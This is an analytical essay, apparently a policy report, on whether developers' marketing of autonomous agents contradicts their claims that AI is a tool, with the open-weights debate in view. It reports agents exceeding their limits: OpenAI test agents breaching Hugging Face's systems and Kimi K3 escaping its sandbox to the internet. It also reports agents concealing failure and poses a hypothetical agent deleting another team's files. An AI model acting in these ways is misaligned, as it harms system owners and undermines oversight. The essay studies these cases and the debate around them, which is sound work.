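In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, NIST staff Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents that agents present novel security threats and that worries about security are holding back adoption. Respondents also thought that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Hugging Face had written a year earlier that AI systems "remain first and foremost digital information systems", and that decades of experience in cybersecurity should guide their protection. This is closer to the respondents' view that existing principles still apply than to their view that those principles need adapting.

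The respondents made mild suggestions for government, including practical guidance, help with sharing information and the promotion of standards, all of which a supporter of open weights could accept. The round was about securing agents, so respondents did not have to decide whether developers should be free to release an agent's weights. Many of the same organisations write to the government often and could have made a different argument elsewhere. Hugging Face, for example, lists eight submissions between June 2024 and December 2025, on subjects from misuse of AI models to scientific research.

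Hugging Face and IBM were among the signers of Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft (2026) published a later version in August, whose signers included a16z, AMD and Amazon. The letter ends with the claim that open weights can expand opportunity, strengthen competition, extend American leadership and "mitigate risk". It also opposes "sweeping restrictions on techniques" that people may use to extract value from closed models, probably a reference to distillation.

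Amazon signed a letter making an economic case for open weights about four months before it advertised Ergo as able to work "autonomously". The letter is a public statement, not a response to a consultation, but it suggests that the economic arguments of 2025 were still the ones a broad group of companies could agree on.

### Chinese developers in the American submissions

None of the statements above that call AI a tool comes from Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The White House invited comments from all interested parties, and searching the 10,068 responses for the companies' names would show whether any of the three took part in 2025. The closest their release materials come to calling AI a tool is Alibaba Cloud's passing description of Qwen3-Coder as one.

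In the American submissions, these companies appear mostly as competitors. Meta cites a Qwen model in 2024 as evidence that other countries are catching up, and notes that open-source AI is a stated policy aim of the Chinese government. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 to warn against burdening American start-ups.

OpenAI goes further and warns that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models "to cause harm". It advises against building on them in critical infrastructure. In this account, the developer harms users who have done nothing wrong. A few paragraphs earlier, OpenAI asked that users be free to direct its own tools as they see fit.

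Both statements could be right if OpenAI is more trustworthy than a company under pressure from an authoritarian state. But the warning holds only if a developer can build lasting behaviour into a model and users may be unable to detect it. If so, the same is true of American models, and the user can't be the only one responsible for what a model does.

OpenAI also warns that DeepSeek must hand over user data if the Chinese authorities demand it. That warning applies to DeepSeek's app and hosted service. Someone who runs the weights on their own computers doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data. Their remaining risk is in how DeepSeek trained the model.

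## Does the language of autonomy contradict the tool framing?

The language of autonomy conflicts with one part of the tool framing, the claim that a user's instructions determine what a model does, but most of the case for open weights doesn't depend on that claim. Examples of one organisation contradicting itself are also hard to find, because few of the companies that boast most about autonomy told the US government that AI is a tool.

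### Organisations that use both descriptions

If Moonshot describes its model as an expert systems architect and Meta compares AI to a camera, the companies disagree with each other, but neither contradicts itself.

A fairer comparison would be with what the Chinese companies tell their own government. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers and policymakers acknowledge the risks of AI. It also reports that Beijing's safety framework warns AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", which is not a warning anyone would give about an ordinary tool.

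Four organisations have used both kinds of language, or something close to it.

| Organisation | On autonomy | On AI as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss is for use "within agentic workflows" (August 2025) | "Our tools" (to the White House, March 2025); "powerful, accessible tools" (gpt-oss post, August 2025) |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer is an "open agentic model" (2026) | AI is "a tool, no different from the printing press" (to NTIA, March 2024) |
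| Hugging Face | DeepSeek-V4 is "one of the best candidates for agentic tasks" (April 2026) | "Open-source AI tools", in passing (to the White House, March 2025) |
| NVIDIA | Kimi K2 Thinking shows "coherent goal-directed behavior" (2025) | Open models are "like any powerful technology" (press statement, July 2026) |

OpenAI used both the language of autonomy and the tool framing in a single launch post, but the autonomy it claimed was too modest to contradict the tool framing much, because a model that searches the web 28 times to answer one question is still a lot like a search engine.

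OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to reconcile with its submission. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. OpenAI had asked the White House to let users "direct our tools as they see fit", but as both developer and user of these models, it failed to direct them. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind", which Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, counts among a series of warnings by leaders of American laboratories. The essay's title contrasts with the phrase "our tools", though a title alone is little evidence of OpenAI's policy.

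Meta's two statements are about two years apart and concern different generations of models. The company has changed in other ways too. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first closed model. So its 2024 comment is poor evidence of its current view of agents.

NVIDIA has come close to calling AI a tool. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that open models "can be misused", as any powerful technology can. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared them to the open-source software movement of the 1980s. Misuse requires a person who misuses the model, so NVIDIA's statement applies better to criminals than to an agent that makes a bad decision during legitimate work.

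The July letter on open weights goes a little further. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signers, including OpenAI, which signed later. The letter says that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signers thus accept that a model can fail without anyone misusing it, and it would be odd to think only closed models can.

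### Hugging Face and its scale of autonomy

Hugging Face hosts most of the models discussed here, often writes to governments, and employs researchers who oppose some kinds of AI agents. It has also promoted an open model for long agentic tasks.

On the day DeepSeek released V4, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) described how open models usually fail as agents. The model stops and the user has to prompt it again, or the record of the job outgrows the available memory. Hugging Face says V4 was built to fix these failures. At one million tokens, V4-Pro's cache of earlier text takes up a tenth of the memory that V3.2's did. Unlike V3.2, V4-Pro also keeps its reasoning when the user sends a new message during a job with tools. This should make supervision easier, because a user can correct the agent mid-job without making it restart its reasoning.

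Hugging Face's post is franker about V4-Pro's limits than most promotion. It calls a million-token context window "just capacity, not performance", and reports that the model's accuracy at finding items in long texts falls from above 0.82 at 256,000 tokens to 0.59 at a million. However, it doesn't discuss which of the model's actions a person should approve.

Fourteen months earlier, four of the company's researchers had published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides systems into five levels according to who controls the program.

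| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | When the program takes one path or another | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | Which functions the program runs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
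| Fully autonomous agent | The creation and running of new code | Nothing |

The researchers collected claims about agents from product pages, surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that several kinds of risk grow as users give up control, and found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. To show the value of a human check, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The paper gives reasons to worry about unsupervised systems, but it contains no experiments with agents and doesn't measure how often such systems go wrong.

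The top level is hard to apply because the paper defines it in two ways. In the table, a system is fully autonomous if the model creates and runs new code. The agent that fixed the login test did that, as does almost any coding agent. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term for systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent in a sound sandbox. The paper's condemnation of full autonomy covers the most common use of V4 only under the table's definition.

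Neither definition requires a system to set its own goals. The researchers' sample code for the top level takes a user's request as its input.

They treat "tool" and "autonomous" as opposites, or nearly so. They write that as an agent becomes more autonomous, it becomes "closer to an artificial worker compared to a tool". They also mention that some people expect AGI, which DeepSeek hopes to build, to be fully autonomous, and reply that people should keep some control over it if anyone builds it.

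Hugging Face doesn't quite contradict itself here. Its submission used "tools" as an ordinary noun, the paper gives the view of four researchers, and a V4 agent could stay within limits they would accept. But Hugging Face advertised V4 as a fix for agents that stop and wait for the user, and those stops also let the user change course.

### Why the two descriptions may be compatible

A defender of the tool framing can accept almost everything in the launch posts. On this view, a person sets the goal, the harness determines what the agent can access, and "autonomous" means only that the agent works unattended, as dishwashers and bread machines do.

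The idea is old. Mitchell and colleagues quote Aristotle imagining a world where "each instrument could do its own work, at the word of command". He still called the thing an instrument. (He thought it would replace slaves, though, so it is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to keep tools and workers apart.)

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It calls AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation. In a footnote, they separate their view from the question of whether a particular user should think of a system as a tool or as something like an intern. By that reasoning, Moonshot could sell K2.6 as a "genuine partner"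 and society could still treat it as a normal technology.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, which organised the July letter. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story someone else began. A person whose plan keeps failing can ask whether it made sense, and doing so makes the plan their own. In their view, a language model can't do this, so it only carries out other people's plans.

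If they are right, responsibility stays with people. But their argument also counts against leaving agents to work unattended, because the longer an agent runs alone, the more it needs to notice when a plan has stopped making sense, and they think it lacks this ability.

Some of the most worried writers also make arguments that allow the language of autonomy to be compatible with the tool framing. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI is very likely to show goal-oriented behaviour once it far surpasses people. This prediction about superintelligence doesn't show that today's developers mean "has its own goals" when they write "autonomous", and the developers' documents mostly show that they don't.

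The argument that an autonomous model can still be a tool works against the view that "agentic" means a model has purposes of its own, but it works less well on control. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people "can and should" stay in control, and they expected controlling AI to make up more and more of human work. A company that advertises work "without human intervention" is offering customers a model they don't have to control.

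### Why they may conflict

Moonshot and Alibaba market their models as sparing users the work of choosing and checking the steps. Meta's comparison with a camera depends on the assumption that the user's prompts "determine the content of the output". But the prompt determines less of the output when an agent decides more of the work for itself.

The dishwasher comparison doesn't help much here. A dishwasher's manufacturer designs a few programs and its owner picks one, so together they choose everything it does. But when K3 selects what to try next in the thirtieth hour of a job, neither Moonshot nor the customer has chosen that step.

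Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examines three incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI and Anthropic models acted against real systems, and stresses that "no one had specifically authorized those actions". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anybody knew the source, blamed an "autonomous AI agent system" but also referred to an attacker who might have used either a hosted or an open model. It was natural to look for a person behind the system. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

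Critics concerned with loss of control see such cases as a warning about the whole approach. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has asked who stays in control as agents gain autonomy, and suggests that nobody may. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, present the year's incidents as a sign that their warnings are coming true. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says it is deeply wrong to view AI as "merely a new tool", and particularly to think that controlling it needs no technical breakthrough.

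These cases are weaker evidence about everyday use than the critics imply. They involve closed models, and the best-known ones happened during security tests in which hacking was already part of the agents' task. But Moon (2026) reports in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* that K3, an open model, found loopholes in a sandbox and reached the internet. The argument that autonomy language is compatible with the tool framing relies on the harness to set the limits, so each escape counts against that argument.

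In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. However, they no longer think control means applying old security methods, and say it will need continued investment as agents improve. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, so even the best-known defenders of the tool view don't think it makes the user solely responsible.

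Developers also choose whether to build models for unattended work. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that total automation is only one direction for AI, and that developers could put more effort into systems that work alongside people. A company that wants officials to think of its model as a tool could build it to be used like one, but Moonshot and Alibaba have mostly advertised their models' ability to work unattended.

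### One 48-hour run

Moonshot AI calls its chip design a "single 48-hour autonomous run", which makes it a useful test of the tool argument. Suppose an engineer at a small company downloads K3, puts it in a harness with access to the office file server and asks it on Friday evening to design a similar chip. When she comes back on Sunday evening, the chip works in simulation. But when the server ran out of space on Saturday night, the agent deleted another team's test results. Her instructions didn't mention the server, and there was no attacker.

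She could not have checked every step without giving up the weekend. Moonshot doesn't report how many tool calls its own chip run made, but K2.6 made roughly 80 an hour in one long coding job and 330 in another. At those rates, a 48-hour run would include between about 3,700 and 16,000 calls, and checking them all at 30 seconds each would take between 31 and 133 hours.

**A model does nothing until someone uses it.** This premise still holds, since the engineer started the run. But it explains less than it would for a single answer, because she did so more than a day before the files disappeared. For the K2.6 agent that answered alarms at Moonshot for five days, the gap between the human decision and the agent's actions was even longer.

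Meta's stronger claim, that the user's prompt determines the output, is weakened most. The prompt described a chip and did not mention old files. The same prompt might not even produce the same result twice. Moonshot tested K3 at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the model's choice of words, and therefore of tool calls. In another run, the agent might have compressed its own files instead.

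Describing a system as autonomous conflicts with calling it a tool when the system chooses what to do as well as working unattended. Working unattended isn't enough to cause the conflict. A time-lapse camera left on a hillside for 48 hours can take a picture every minute without supervision, but it is still plainly a tool because the photographer chose where it pointed and how often it fired.

**The user is responsible for any harm.** This premise is at least partly true. The engineer gave an agent permission to delete files and went home, although Moonshot had warned that K3 could make unexpected decisions. The claim that only she is responsible seems weaker, because the same warning attributes K3's behaviour to its training, in which she had no part. The harness may also have allowed deletion by default, in which case its maker is partly responsible too.

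Kapoor and Narayanan's position doesn't settle her case. They want companies to be liable for "their agents", and in the Hugging Face breach OpenAI had both built and run the agents. Here Moonshot trained the model and the engineer's employer ran it, so it is unclear whose agent it was. In another 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to rules that put the burden on companies that build tools "that could, in principle, be misused". That objection concerns malicious users, and the engineer didn't misuse anything, so it doesn't help decide who should pay here.

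The run doesn't disprove the premise that open weights add little risk, since the engineer could have rented a closed model and lost the same files. Open and closed models differ in what the developer can do afterwards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers can't revoke or update weights after releasing them, Axios reports. If Moonshot trained K3 to ask before deleting anything, it could put the new version on its own servers, but the engineer's copy would stay the same until she replaced it, which matters more when nobody is watching that copy work.

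NVIDIA replied that the risks of misuse are not unique to open systems. That is true of the deleted files too, but it doesn't answer the point about updates. The July breach is better evidence about agents than about openness, because it happened even though OpenAI had full control over the weights. It is therefore odd that Axios calls the breach a live test of Amodei's argument.

The comparison should also count benefits. When Hugging Face investigated the breach, the hosted models it tried first refused to process the attack records. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and agents using that model went through more than 17,000 events in hours, which it says would usually take days. This argument for open weights depends on the models being good agents.

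The run supports the conclusion that rules should apply to use, because the engineer's company decided what the agent could delete. The further conclusion that rules should not apply to release can no longer rest on the claim that only users are responsible, so it needs another defence.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so they argue that restricting them would gain little time and require increasingly intrusive controls. They would rather put the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm from any source. In the engineer's office, that would mean backing up the file server, which works just as well if a burst pipe destroys the files. The defence is strongest where recovery is easy, as it is with test results.

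People who reject the tool framing can also agree with the conclusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct for other reasons. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* warns about the danger in its title, but its author doesn't support regulating open-source AI today. Calling a model an agent therefore doesn't commit anyone to restricting its weights.

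### Do the launch posts simply exaggerate?

The apparent conflict might come from advertising that exaggerates the agents' autonomy. If users have to direct the agents more than Moonshot and Alibaba admit in their posts, the tool framing is closer to the truth.

There is good reason to suspect that some claims about autonomy are exaggerated. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) questions one such claim and calls for independent evaluation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The longest advertised runs are mostly on tasks with easily verified results, so a buyer with open-ended work should expect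 less. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), another paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan recommends measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

But a post can exaggerate how well an agent works and still be accurate about how little anyone supervises it. A user who is asleep isn't directing her agent, whether it does the job well or badly. In the engineer's case, the other team would have lost its results even if the chip had been useless. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents running on Chinese models have learnt to conceal failure, which would make a bad run harder to spot on Sunday evening. Exaggeration probably accounts for some of the impressive hours and days reported in the posts, but that does little to restore the claim that the user determines what happens.

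A company would also find this defence uncomfortable to use, because it would have to tell officials that its product needs close direction while telling customers that it doesn't.

### Do the two kinds of text answer different questions?

Describing a model as autonomous need not contradict calling it a tool, because the two descriptions answer different questions. Buyers want to know how much work a model can take over, while officials want to know who should have which duties. Meta's camera comparison, for example, was part of an answer about copyright. Similarly, a removal company can promise to do all the work for its customers and still limit its liability for broken plates.

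This explanation fits the evidence better than exaggeration does, because the same organisations used different language when asked a different question. In 2026, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* asked how to secure agents. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Meta, replied with four security concerns rather than a comparison to printing presses. The first was "Rogue Action", meaning that an agent may do something unintended or harmful. The Forum also wrote that greater autonomy increases the potential scope and impact of errors.

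Meta's statement that prompts determine the output is partly a claim about how the technology works, so it can't be true for the copyright office and false for the customer. The statement was reasonable for image generation in 2024. However, an official drafting rules for agents that run all weekend can't treat it as Meta's position on those agents, because nobody had asked Meta about them.
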